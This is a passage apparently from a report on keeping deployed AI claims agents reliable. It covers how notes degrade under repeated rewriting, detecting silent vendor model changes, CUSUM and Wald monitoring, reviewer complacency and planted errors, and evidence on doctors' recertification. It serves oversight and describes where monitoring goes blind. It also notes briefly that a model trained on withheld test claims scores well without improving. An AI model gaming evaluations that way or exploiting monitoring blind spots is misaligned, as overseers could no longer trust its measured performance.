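Many agents keep written notes from one task to the next. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a set of 19 visual puzzles that it had already solved without notes. The model rewrote its notes after each puzzle, with access to the correct solutions. After repeated rounds, it solved about 54% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its notes in a single pass over all the puzzles, it still solved every one, so the repeated rewriting seems to have caused the decline.

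A model may solve a puzzle on one attempt and fail on the next, so starting from puzzles it has just solved can exaggerate the fall in accuracy. In a fairer check, with ten runs on 33 puzzles, accuracy averaged 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of rewriting and 38.5% after ten rounds.

Zhang and colleagues also let coding agents manage their notes as they liked over 400 steps.

| Model | Accuracy without notes | Best accuracy with notes | Accuracy after 400 steps |
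|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined, though Claude Sonnet 5 still finished above its starting point. They declined partly because they dropped the conditions under which a lesson held. For example, a claims agent might correctly note that burst-pipe claims under $2,000 rarely need a surveyor, then drop the $2,000 limit a few rewrites later.

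Deleting a bad note from an agent's memory may not remove the error it introduced. A faulty rule shapes the agent's later work, and the agent then draws new rules from that work. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this "error reproduction" in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They had more success with agents that stored only records of what happened and worked out new guidance for each task.

In *MemGuard*'s experiments (2026), however, agents with a growing store of lessons gradually overtook agents without one. An insurer therefore can't assume that an agent's notes get worse with age, but it should keep dated copies so that it can restore an earlier version if they do.

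### Further training

Training a model on new tasks can damage its old abilities directly, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The same weights serve many tasks, so a vendor that trains a model on injury claims may disturb weights that the model uses for burst pipes. Yu and colleagues work out how much harm a small training step does to a model that starts at its best on the old tasks. If the step has size η and direction g, the error on old tasks rises by about

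(η²/2) · gᵀHg

where H describes how sharply that error rises in each direction. Suppose a model has only two weights, and moving them by a and b adds 50a² + 0.5b² to the error on old tasks. Moving the first weight by 0.1 adds 0.5. Moving the second by 0.5 adds only 0.125, so a change five times as large does a quarter of the harm. The size of an update is therefore a poor guide to the damage. One way to limit it is to penalise changes to the weights that matter most for the old tasks, but only the vendor can do this, and it may not know which tasks an insurer cares about.

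### What a one-letter test can detect

Vendors can retrain, replace or compress a model without changing the name that customers use for it. Compression saves money by storing each weight less precisely. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes from outside. The software sends the letter "x" to an endpoint, the address through which customers reach a model, and requests one token (a word or part of a word) in reply. Some endpoints also return the log-probabilities of several possible tokens, which are the logarithms of how likely the model was to produce each one.

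These numbers vary a little from one request to the next, so the test compares averages. If āᵢ is the average log-probability of token i over 24 hourly requests, b̄ᵢ is the average over the next 24 and n is the number of tokens, the test calculates

S = (1/n) · Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

For example, if the averages for three tokens move from −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 to −0.6, −2.7 and −4.9, the differences are 0.1, 1.5 and 1.9, and their average, S, is about 1.17. The researchers recorded a suspected change when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

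The researchers ran the test every hour for more than four months on 189 endpoints from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, testing one endpoint hourly costs about $0.14 a year. They asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two would not give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly.

None of this shows that any of the models became worse, because an improvement would also set off the test. The test is so sensitive that in laboratory trials it often detected a single step of further training, which might change fewer than one claim decision in a thousand. In one of the 37 cases, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text. But an endpoint test would have missed all three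 changes to Claude Code, because they were outside the endpoint.

The results also don't show the rate of decline, which an insurer needs to schedule tests. The 37 changes amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year, close to the one decline a year in the earlier calculation, but an unknown share of them were declines. The rate of change also differed between providers. It was 2.2 a year at Fireworks, while OpenAI's endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation. If OpenAI's true rate had been 0.86 and changes came independently, the chance of seeing none would have been about 0.3%.

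*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for model changes that needs only the replies, because only 23% of the endpoints in one large marketplace reported log-probabilities. The test uses short inputs on which two replies are almost exactly tied, so an unchanged model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. A provider's public log confirms one of these changes, in which a model with about 14 billion weights, which may well be better, replaced one with 7 billion.

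A customer has to test the work itself to find out whether a change matters. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave seven Claude models the same 25 programming prompts, running each prompt three to five times per model. Code for databases and logins remained sound from one model to the next, but tasks that required a strict output format went wrong more often. Some newer models returned errors or wrapped the answer in extra information. One function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which Chishti and colleagues take as a sign of a hidden change. But identical prompts also gave varying results in other runs, so the failure could just as well have been chance.

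Format failures explain much of the dispute over an early study of this kind. Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in 2023 that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly had fallen from 52% to 10% between March and June. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the two versions compared were openly different. Critics also objected that the study measured behaviour and not ability, because a model that adds a line of explanation around a correct program fails the test even if it is no worse at programming. The distinction affects the remedy. If the insurer's payment software can't read the agent's replies, claimants go unpaid however capable the agent is, but an engineer may be able to fix the format in an afternoon.

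### Prediction models in hospitals

A system can also get worse when nobody changes it. The best evidence comes from medicine, where hospitals use models to predict which patients are in danger. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four such systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months while their models, inputs and thresholds stayed fixed.

The table gives discrimination and calibration slope. Discrimination is the chance that a system predicts a higher risk for a patient who has the outcome than for one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The calibration slope should be 1, and a lower figure means the predicted risks are too extreme.

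| System predicts | Discrimination before use | Discrimination after six months | Slope before use | Slope after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| A diagnosis, from laboratory data | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| A bad outcome, from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

In the first two systems, the slope dropped to about 0.87 within the first six months, while discrimination barely changed. The systems could still rank patients almost as well as before but had become worse at estimating each patient's risk. Similarly, an insurer's agent that refers claims with an estimated fraud risk above 20% might still pick out the most suspicious claims but refer far too many or too few.

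Missing, late or unavailable data accounted for an extra 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration, compared with only 5% to 7% for changes in the mix of patients. For example, recent blood pressure readings or laboratory results were more often absent when the system made its prediction. In the insurer's case, plumbers might start sending invoices a week later, so the agent would have to settle claims without them.

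The associations Kopanitsa found could have other causes. For example, if doctors act on a warning and the patient recovers, the prediction looks wrong even though it was useful. Four systems in one organisation are also not enough to show how fast such models usually lose accuracy. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, which used a registry of intensive-care patients in Poland, suggests a milder problem. Many of the links between patients' characteristics and death changed between 2010 and 2020, but a model from the earlier years could still rank later patients by risk well. It predicted too many deaths in the last part of the decade, but hospitals could correct this by resetting the baseline risk.

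Updating a model can help when conditions change. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, which covers 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, found that models performed significantly better during the COVID-19 pandemic if researchers updated them whenever monitoring detected a shift in the data. An insurer that never updated its agent, for fear of breaking it, would give up this benefit.

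### Better on average, worse at the permitted task

New versions of AI systems usually do better overall than the ones they replace. When Anthropic re-examined the code that had caused its March bug, Opus 4.7 found the fault and Opus 4.6 did not. But a permission covers particular tasks, and a new version may be worse at those even if it is better overall.

Suppose the insurer lets its agent pay burst-pipe claims without review, while the officer reviews the agent's drafts for all other claims. The vendor offers a new model, and these are the true numbers of errors each model would make.

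| Type of claim | Claims | Errors with the old model | Errors with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscreens | 500 | 20 (4%) | 5 (1%) |
| Storm damage | 300 | 18 (6%) | 9 (3%) |
| Burst pipes | 200 | 2 (1%) | 8 (4%) |
| All | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 22 (2.2%) |

The new model makes just over half as many errors overall as the old one, but four times as many on the only claims that nobody checks before payment.

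*EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) found a real case of this kind just by giving agents more tools. Agents completed 30.2% of 454 workplace tasks with a full catalogue of tools, and 26.0% with only the tools each task required. But as the catalogue grew in stages, the agents became worse at tasks from earlier stages, even though they still had every tool those tasks needed. In *SEAGym* (2026), an agent that kept revising its harness had a net gain on 80 tasks but permanently lost one that it used to solve.

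Some of these losses happen by chance. The memory system in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) raised average scores by 10.7 percentage points, but the agent failed some tasks that it had solved without memory. An agent without memory also fails some of those tasks when it tries them again. Before blaming an update, the insurer should therefore run the old version twice on the same claims and count how many results change.

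*Harness Continual Learning* (2026) proposes that an agent adopt a change to its harness only if the agent still passes its earlier tasks. The insurer could apply the same rule to each permission, with a separate set of test claims for each. In the example above, it could use the new model for windscreens and storm damage and keep the old one for burst pipes. If the vendor withdrew the old model, the insurer should send burst-pipe claims back to the officer, even though the new model is better on average.

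## Whether a decline can be detected in time

An update can make an agent worse overnight, but the wrong payments that reveal the decline turn up slowly. Suppose the claims agent's error rate rises from 1% to 3% while reviewers check a random five of its 100 claims a day. They would find an error about once every 20 days before the decline and about once a week after it. Two errors in a fortnight could therefore result from a decline or from bad luck, and while the insurer waits for more evidence, the agent makes about two extra errors a day.

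### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test for factory inspectors that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It compares two explanations after every observation, here an error rate of 1% and one of 3%, and keeps a running total of scores:

score for an error = ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.10

score for a correct claim = ln(0.97/0.99) = −0.0204

An error is three times as likely if the agent has declined, so each error raises the total a lot. A correct claim is only slightly less likely if the agent has declined, so it takes about 54 correct claims to cancel one error.

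The insurer picks two risks in advance. If α is the chance of condemning a sound agent and β is the chance of clearing one that has declined, testing stops when the total reaches either of these limits:

upper limit = ln((1 − β)/α)

lower limit = ln(β/(1 − α))

With both risks at 5%, the limits are 2.94 and −2.94. Four errors in the first 75 claims would raise the alarm, and 145 correct claims in a row would clear the agent.

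The average score of a claim from the declined agent shows how long this takes:

D = 0.03 × 1.10 − 0.97 × 0.0204 = 0.0132

The total ends near 2.94 in 95% of cases and near −2.94 in the other 5%, so its average rise is 0.9 × 2.94 = 2.65. Dividing by the average rise per claim, 0.0132, gives about 200 reviewed claims. At five a day, that takes 40 days, during which the agent makes about 80 extra errors, costing $20,000 at $250 each. This calculation uses Wald's approximation; the true number of claims is a little higher because the last error usually takes the total past the limit. A test with the number of claims fixed in advance would need about 500 for the same two risks.

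Larger declines take much less time to detect. If the error rate jumped to 10%, the same test would need about 32 reviews, or roughly a week. A rise to only 2% would take about 680 reviews, or 135 days, even with a test designed for it. The agent would make one extra error a day during that time, so the smaller decline would do more damage than the rise to 3% before anyone found it.

### A chart that restarts at zero

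Wald's test ends once it reaches a decision, but the insurer has to keep monitoring. If the insurer kept adding to the same total, a good record would make a later decline harder to detect. After 200 correct claims in a row, the total would be −4.1, and the next four errors would only bring it back to about zero.

The British statistician E. S. Page solved this in 1954 with the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. It uses the same scores but never lets the total fall below zero. If sₙ is the score of the latest claim, the new total is

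Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + sₙ)

The table follows 150 reviewed claims, with an alarm limit of 3.5.

| Claims | Result | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | All correct | 0 |
| 61 | Error | 1.10 |
| 62–81 | All correct | 0.69 |
| 82 | Error | 1.79 |
| 83–122 | All correct | 0.97 |
| 123 | Error | 2.07 |
| 124–133 | All correct | 1.87 |
| 134 | Error | 2.97 |
| 135–149 | All correct | 2.66 |
| 150 | Error | 3.76 (alarm) |

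The first 60 correct claims earn the agent no credit. After an alarm, somebody investigates and the chart starts again from zero.

According to a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a slightly modified CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any method with the same rate of false alarms. The proof assumes that the insurer knows both error rates and that the errors are independent, but real errors often come in clusters. If one plumber's new invoice layout confused the agent, three errors in a day could trigger the alarm even though the agent handled everything else as well as before.

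### The price of fewer false alarms

Even an agent whose error rate never changes will eventually cross the limit by chance. A higher limit makes these false alarms rarer but delays the alarm when performance really has declined. Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, measured this trade-off for several charts, including for a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3%. The simplest chart groups cases into batches and raises an alarm when a batch has far more errors than usual. The last two columns apply the paper's results to the claims agent, at five reviews a day.

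| Chart | Average reviews between false alarms | Average reviews to find the decline | Days | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 30 | 840 | 150 | 30 | 60 |
| Batches of 100 | 3,200 | 300 | 60 | 120 |
| Batches of 200 | 14,400 | 600 | 120 | 240 |
| CUSUM | 14,400 | 320 | 64 | 128 |

With batches of 30, the insurer would get a false alarm about twice a year. The CUSUM would give one about every eight years and still detect the decline in roughly half the time it would take with batches of 200.

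According to Xie and colleagues' survey, when false alarms are rare, making them ten times rarer adds at least ln(10)/D reviews to the delay. For the claims agent, that is 2.30/0.0132, or 175 reviews, which means 35 more days and 70 more errors per decline.

The insurer can use this to set its limit. Suppose a lower limit gives a false alarm every 1,440 reviews and a higher one every 14,400. The higher limit would prevent about 1.1 false alarms a year, but with one decline a year the insurer would also pay for 70 more errors, or $17,500. That is worthwhile only if a false alarm costs more than about $15,000. If a false alarm means that the claims officer approves all 100 payments a day for a week, at $10 per approval, it costs $7,000, so the insurer should choose the lower limit and accept more false alarms.

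### Following surgeons' results

CUSUM charts have had a long trial in surgery, where patients differ in how likely they are to die. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend a version that adjusts for this. If p is a patient's predicted risk of death and R is the rise in the odds of death that the chart should detect, usually a doubling, the scores are

death: ln(R/(1 − p + Rp))

survival: ln(1/(1 − p + Rp))

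With R = 2, the death of a patient with a 5% risk adds 0.64 to the total, while the death of one with a 40% risk adds 0.36. Survival lowers the total by 0.05 for the first patient and 0.34 for the second. A surgeon who takes on hard cases is therefore at no disadvantage, provided the predicted risks are right. An insurer could score difficult claims the same way, which would weaken the agent's incentive to pass them to the officer.

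Steiner and Woodall compared this chart with a popular display that adds up expected minus actual deaths and has no floor at zero. They simulated surgeons with a death rate of 10% who then lost six patients in a row, just before their hundredth operation. At that operation, the CUSUM was over its limit in every simulation, but the older display was over its limit in only 32%, because many of the surgeons had previously had fewer deaths than expected. Neither method detected small declines well. When the death rate rose from 10% to 12.5%, the CUSUM was over its limit in 12% of simulations 100 operations later, and the older display in 7%.

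Surgeons find the older display easier to read, so Steiner and Woodall suggest showing it to them while the CUSUM runs in the background. In *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024) also aim to give surgeons a chart they can follow without statistical training.

Whether a surgeon's results trigger a warning can depend on how the monitoring chart is designed. *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons* tracked operating times and nerve injuries after each operation. One surgeon's operating times triggered no alarms on a classical CUSUM chart but four on the study's own version, the first at the 52nd operation.

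An investigator who picks a test after seeing bad results can get almost any answer. St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants in September 2000 over concern about rising deaths. Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004), in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, applied seven tests to all 371 transplants since 1986, of which 21% had ended in death within 30 days. At the end of the series, three tests showed a death rate above the 15% benchmark and four did not. Poloniecki and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate of a test chosen after the results are seen.

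They also show that repeating an ordinary significance test after every case raises the chance of a false alarm. A test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% had a 17% chance of a false alarm at some point in the series, and if the series never ended, a false alarm would be certain. A manager who checks the agent's error rate every morning and acts on the first "significant" rise makes this mistake. The insurer should choose the chart, the limit and the response before monitoring starts.

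### Daily reviews or a test every 54 days

An insurer that runs a fixed test every 54 days, the interval worked out earlier, finds a decline after 27 days on average. Wald's test takes 40 days with five reviews a day, but it costs less. At $4 a claim, five reviews a day cost $20, while a fixed test of 500 claims every 54 days works out to $37 a day. For $37 a day, the insurer could review about nine claims daily, and Wald's test would then take 22 days.

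| Method | Cost per day | Average days to find the decline | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500-claim test every 54 days | $37 | 27 | 54 |
| Wald's test, five reviews a day | $20 | 40 | 80 |
| Wald's test, nine reviews a day | $37 | 22 | 44 |
| CUSUM, nine reviews a day | $37 | 35 | 69 |

The figures for Wald's test assume that the test starts on the day the decline begins. Nobody knows that day in advance, so the CUSUM is the more realistic comparison. With a false alarm every 14,400 reviews, or about once in four years at this pace, the CUSUM takes 35 days to detect the decline.

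The periodic test has a similar false-alarm rate. If ten or more errors in 500 claims count as a failure, a sound agent fails about 3% of the tests, or roughly one every five years. An agent with a 3% error rate passes about 7% of the time, which raises the average delay from 27 days to 31. For the same money and about as many false alarms, the periodic test is slightly faster than the chart, because all 500 claims test the agent as it is that day, while the chart needs evidence to build up after the decline. The gap widens if live reviews cost more than test claims. At $10 per review, $37 a day covers fewer than four reviews, and even Wald's test would take 54 days.

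Daily reviews cover the claims the agent is currently paying, so they can reveal changes that a test built from old claims would miss, such as claimants starting to send AI-generated photographs. The insurer can also make better use of its reviewers by varying how many claims they check each day. They might check five a day until the CUSUM passes a warning level of 2, then check all 100 for two days. This supplies the 200 reviews that would otherwise take 40 days.

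Narrow permissions make detection harder. If the agent can be demoted on one skill at a time, each skill needs its own chart. Five reviews a day spread over five types of claim give each chart only one, and detecting a rise from 1% to 3% on any one chart takes about 200 days.

### Failures too rare to count

Some failures are so harmful that even one in 100,000 claims would be too many, for example if the agent sent a customer's medical file to a stranger. The insurer may never have seen this happen, but a clean record only limits how common the failure can be. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

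(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the insurer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this rule to surgeons who report no deaths in a series of keyhole operations, and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

To show that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 claims, the insurer needs about 300,000 claims without one. At 100 claims a day, every day of the year, that takes just over eight years if someone checks every claim for the failure, and about 164 years if someone checks only five a day. A single failure along the way raises the number needed to about 474,000.

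The agent is unlikely to stay the same for that long. If the vendor replaces the model once a year, each version settles 36,500 claims, and a year without the failure shows only that its rate is below about one in 12,000. To combine results from several versions, the insurer would have to assume that the updates did not change that rate, which is the very thing in doubt.

Noticing that a rare failure has become more common is about as hard. By Wald's approximation, detecting a rise from one failure in 100,000 claims to three in 100,000 takes about 200,000 claims, or five and a half years of checking every claim. Surgery has the same problem. According to Harrison and colleagues, about 0.08% of patients die after thyroid surgery, and a surgeon is unlikely to do enough of these operations in a career to reveal a death rate five times as high.

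The insurer can instead count a more common event that comes before the failure. For every medical file that reaches a stranger, the agent may have opened the wrong customer's file hundreds of times and then closed it. If that happens on one claim in 200, the insurer will see a rise in the logs within weeks. But these near misses can have different causes from the failure itself, so the insurer still needs a limit that doesn't depend on monitoring, such as software that stops the agent from attaching medical files to outgoing messages.

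### When reviewers stop looking

These calculations assume that a reviewer recognises every error. If the officer catches eight in ten, a rise from 1% to 3% appears in her corrections as a rise from 0.8% to 2.4%, and Wald's test needs about 250 reviews instead of 200. If she catches four in ten, it needs about 510. She may also become less careful after hundreds of correct claims, because she has little reason to expect an error in the next one. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, cite research which found that experts as well as novices rely too much on automated suggestions.

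Wald's test can miss a decline in the agent if her attention also falls. If the agent's error rate triples to 3% while her catch rate halves from 80% to 40%, she corrects 1.2% of claims, and a test designed to distinguish a correction rate of 0.8% from one of 2.4% would miss the decline about three times in four.

The insurer can measure the officer's attention by planting errors, as airports do with their X-ray screeners. Airport software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that the threat was false. The insurer could add a wrong settlement to the officer's sample every week and cancel it before any money goes out.

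A fall from 80% to 40% is so large that very few planted errors are needed to detect it. By the same arithmetic as before, Wald's test needs about seven, or slightly more because the total moves in large steps. At one planted error a week, the insurer would know within about two months.

Planted errors also help to correct the agent's figures. If the officer corrects a share c of the claims she reviews and catches a share r of the planted errors, the agent's true error rate is roughly

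p ≈ c/r

With a correction rate of 0.8%, a catch rate of 80% implies that the agent errs on 1% of claims, and a catch rate of 40% implies 2%. The estimate is rough when there are few planted errors. If she catches eight of 20, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from 19% to 64%, so the agent's error rate could be anywhere from 1.3% to 4.2%, even before allowing for chance in the correction rate.

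The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If the insurer only changes digits in the totals, the officer may learn to check only the totals, and would then score well while missing inflated repair bills. She should know that the insurer plants errors, but not when. Her corrections of planted errors must not count toward the agent's correction rate.

Another method needs no planted errors. Two reviewers check the same claims separately, and the insurer counts the errors that both found. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds ten and eight are the same, then the first reviewer caught eight of the second's ten, or 80%. If her 12 errors are about 80% of the total, there were about 15 in all. The two found 14 between them, so they probably missed one. This works only if they miss errors independently. If both have seen the agent's draft and trust it, they may overlook the same errors and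 seem more thorough than they are.

### Measurements that miss the failure

The figures can be wrong even when reviewers do their job. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title term for a failure during which every measurement in use looks the same as it would if the system were working. The paper distinguishes failures that an available monitor would have caught from those that no available signal can reveal.

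AI-generated photographs could cause the second kind of blindness. A reviewer who sees the same convincing picture of a flooded kitchen as the agent will approve the same wrong payment, and more reviews won't help. The insurer needs a different measurement, such as monthly in-person inspections of a few randomly chosen houses.

Bajaj collected 36 public failures from court records, regulators' files, company reports and the press. In 19 of them no alert went off, and people found the problem through an audit, a complaint or a manual check. The median time to detection was two hours for infrastructure failures and 30 days for the five cases in which the evaluation had failed.

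These numbers are only a rough guide. Bajaj labelled the incidents herself, though a second engineer checked 20 of them and agreed with her on the type of failure in every case. Public records also favour serious incidents. Failures that nobody has discovered can't appear in the collection, so the true share of silent ones may be higher. One of her examples, the British Post Office's accounting system Horizon, was not AI. It is still a good warning for an insurer, because the Post Office assumed Horizon's output was correct when it checked the accounts, and more than 700 people who ran its branches were wrongly prosecuted.

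A test set can gradually become worse at detecting a decline as the work changes. Suppose the agent errs on 1% of claims with genuine photographs and 11% of claims with AI-generated ones. Once a fifth of claimants send AI-generated photographs, its overall error rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. The old test contains only genuine photographs and still shows 1%. If the insurer replaces 100 of the 500 test claims with recent ones each time it runs the test, it can detect such changes and still use the other 400 to compare the agent with its past results. It should also withhold the test claims from the vendor, since a model trained on them would score well without being any better at the job.

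Abbas and colleagues propose a simple check for the moment when one version replaces another. Both versions handle the same requests, and the operator counts how often they choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, declining to answer or passing the case to a person. If g(x) is the outcome a version chooses for request x, the measure is

D(old, new) = probability that g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)

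Comparing the old and new agents claim by claim can reveal a change that totals hide. Suppose each agent refers 60 of 500 test claims to the officer, but only 40 of these are the same claims. Both agents refer 12% of claims, but each refers 20 that the other does not, so 40 outcomes, or 8%, have changed. The one-letter test described earlier shows only that a model has changed, whereas this check also identifies which claims to review. It needs no answer key, so the officer has to examine only the 40 claims whose outcomes changed.

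Abbas and colleagues stress that a changed outcome may be an improvement, and that the measure misses changes within one type of outcome. If the old agent paid $400 for a carpet and the new one pays $4,000, both outcomes count as "paid" and the measure stays at zero. The insurer therefore also has to compare the amounts. The check doesn't help when the claims change but the agent doesn't, because there is no new version to compare.

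Some permissions produce hardly any data. If the agent drafts settlements for a dozen house fires a year, collecting 200 reviewed claims would take almost 17 years. A year with no errors in 12 drafts is still compatible with an error rate of 22%. (The 3/n rule, which is less exact for small samples, gives 25%.) The CUSUM doesn't change between fires, so on a dashboard an agent with no recent work looks the same as one with a long run of correct claims. To distinguish them, the insurer can show the number and date of the latest reviews beside each chart and set a minimum number of reviews per quarter. If too few claims arrive to meet that minimum, the agent can work through stored house-fire claims that it has not seen before.

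## Whether renewal requirements improve outcomes, and what contraction costs

Renewal tests take money and working time, and whoever fails one loses work. An insurer should require them only if they lead to better decisions. Nobody has tested whether they do for claims officers or AI agents, but researchers have studied the question in American doctors, helped by a medical board's rule change on a known date.

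### Doctors certified just before and after 1990

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) once gave internists certificates for life and let them renew voluntarily. Fewer than a tenth of eligible doctors renewed, according to *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* (Peri and Eisenberg, 2025). In 1990 ABIM began requiring newly certified internists to renew within ten years, but doctors who already had certificates kept them for life.

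A doctor who certified in 1989 was therefore exempt, while one who certified in 1991 was not. The two had trained at nearly the same time and were at similar career stages when the first renewals fell due. Their certification dates had little to do with their ability or their willingness to sit another test. This makes the change a natural experiment, because the rule sorted doctors into groups almost as a researcher would.

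*Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement and ambulatory care-sensitive hospitalizations* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2014) compared 956 internists from 1991 with 974 from 1989. The study followed about 154,000 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, and counted hospital admissions that better outpatient care might have prevented.

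| | Had to renew | Exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable admissions per 1,000 patients, 1999–2000 | 37.9 | 37.0 |
| Avoidable admissions per 1,000 patients, 2002–2005 | 61.8 | 61.4 |
| Rise | 23.9 | 24.4 |
| Yearly cost per patient, 1999–2000 | $5,157 | $5,133 |
| Yearly cost per patient, 2002–2005 | $7,633 | $7,793 |
| Rise | $2,476 | $2,660 |

The patients were older in the second period, so both figures rose in both groups. The relevant comparison is how much they rose in each group. After statistical adjustment, the rise in admissions differed by only 0.1 per 1,000 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.9). If renewal prevented any admissions, it probably prevented fewer than 3% of them. Costs, however, rose by $167 less per patient for the doctors who had to renew (95% confidence interval $64 to $271).

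Each doctor who had to renew had about 88 patients in the sample, so the saving of $167 a patient comes to about $14,700 a year per doctor. Peri and Eisenberg put the cost of renewal for a specialist at about $23,000 over ten years, or $2,300 a year. If renewal caused the saving, the saving was about six times the cost, although the doctors paid and Medicare benefited. Lower spending doesn't necessarily mean better care, however, and Gray and Vandergrift are researchers at ABIM, which had an interest in the result.

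*Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, by Hayes, Jackson and colleagues in the same issue of *JAMA*, compared 71 internists who had time-limited certificates with 34 whose certificates had no time limit. The doctors worked at four medical centres for veterans and cared for 68,213 patients. The two groups did not differ significantly on ten measures of care, such as cancer screening and blood pressure control in diabetes.

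This comparison is weaker. Lifelong certificates all date from before the change, so their holders were generally older. Hayes and colleagues adjusted for years since certification, but it is hard to separate the effects of age and exemption when the date of certification determines both. Some of their estimates were also very imprecise. The odds of giving aspirin after a heart attack could have been anywhere from 42% lower to 68% higher among doctors with expiring certificates.

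### Doctors who renew and doctors who do not

Renewal looks better in comparisons of doctors who renewed with doctors who let their certificates lapse. *Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status*, funded mainly by that board, covers 1,260 internists who certified in 1991, of whom 786 were still certified 20 years later. Patients of those 786 more often had the recommended tests on five of six measures, by 1.7 to 4.6 percentage points. For example, 72% of their eligible patients had mammograms, compared with 68% for the other 474 doctors.

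The American Board of Medical Specialties cites studies from seven specialties in which state licensing boards disciplined doctors less often if they stayed certified. Among anaesthesiologists who certified between 2000 and 2005, 8.2% of those who missed the ten-year deadline for renewal faced discipline, compared with 1.9% of those who met it. Yet the overall rate of discipline did not change significantly when the anaesthesiology board stopped issuing lifelong certificates in 2000.

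Selection can explain both results, because careful doctors may be more likely to renew. Suppose an insurer offers its 100 claims officers a renewal course that teaches them nothing. Eighty are careful and err on 1% of claims, and 20 are careless and err on 5%. Nine in ten careful officers renew, but only half of the careless ones do.

| | Careful officers | Careless officers | Average error rate |
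|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed | 72 | 10 | 1.5% |
| Let it lapse | 8 | 10 | 3.2% |
| Everyone | 80 | 20 | 1.8% |

The officers who let their permission lapse make twice as many errors, although the course made no difference to anyone, so comparing them with the officers who renewed would make the course look effective. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing all the doctors who had to renew, including those who never did, with all those who were exempt.

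A course that teaches nothing could still help the insurer by filtering out officers who make more errors. If the 18 officers who lapsed stopped settling claims, the average error rate would fall from 1.8% to 1.5%. But the filter works only if a lapse has consequences, and many American hospitals let doctors keep practicing after their certificates expire. That may be one reason the 1990 change had so little effect on admissions.

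The difference in discipline rates probably isn't only because diligent doctors are more likely to renew. Internists who did not pass the renewal examination within ten years were about twice as likely to be disciplined, even after allowing for how supervisors had rated their professionalism in training. Those who failed the examination were disciplined at about the same rate as those who never took it, and the rate fell steadily as scores rose. This suggests that knowledge matters as well as willingness to follow rules. Among anaesthesiologists, however, only one of the 48 who failed the examination but met every other requirement was disciplined. This is evidence against a role for knowledge, but 48 doctors are too few to settle the matter. Staff or directors of the boards produced both sets of figures.

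### Short tests several times a year

Most of this evidence concerns the old ten-year examination, which many doctors no longer take. Since 2022 ABIM has offered a "longitudinal" assessment of 30 questions a quarter. Doctors learn the right answer after each question and receive a pass or fail result after five years. According to ABIM, more than 92,000 doctors now take part, and 85% of those due for an assessment in 2026 chose it over the examination.

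ABIM (2025) compared scores on the new test with patients' outcomes, covering more than 4,000 hospital doctors and 260,000 admissions. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores had 4.1 fewer deaths within seven days per 1,000 admissions than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. But the admissions came from the two years before the doctors joined the programme, so the test cannot have caused the difference and at most identified doctors whose patients already did better.

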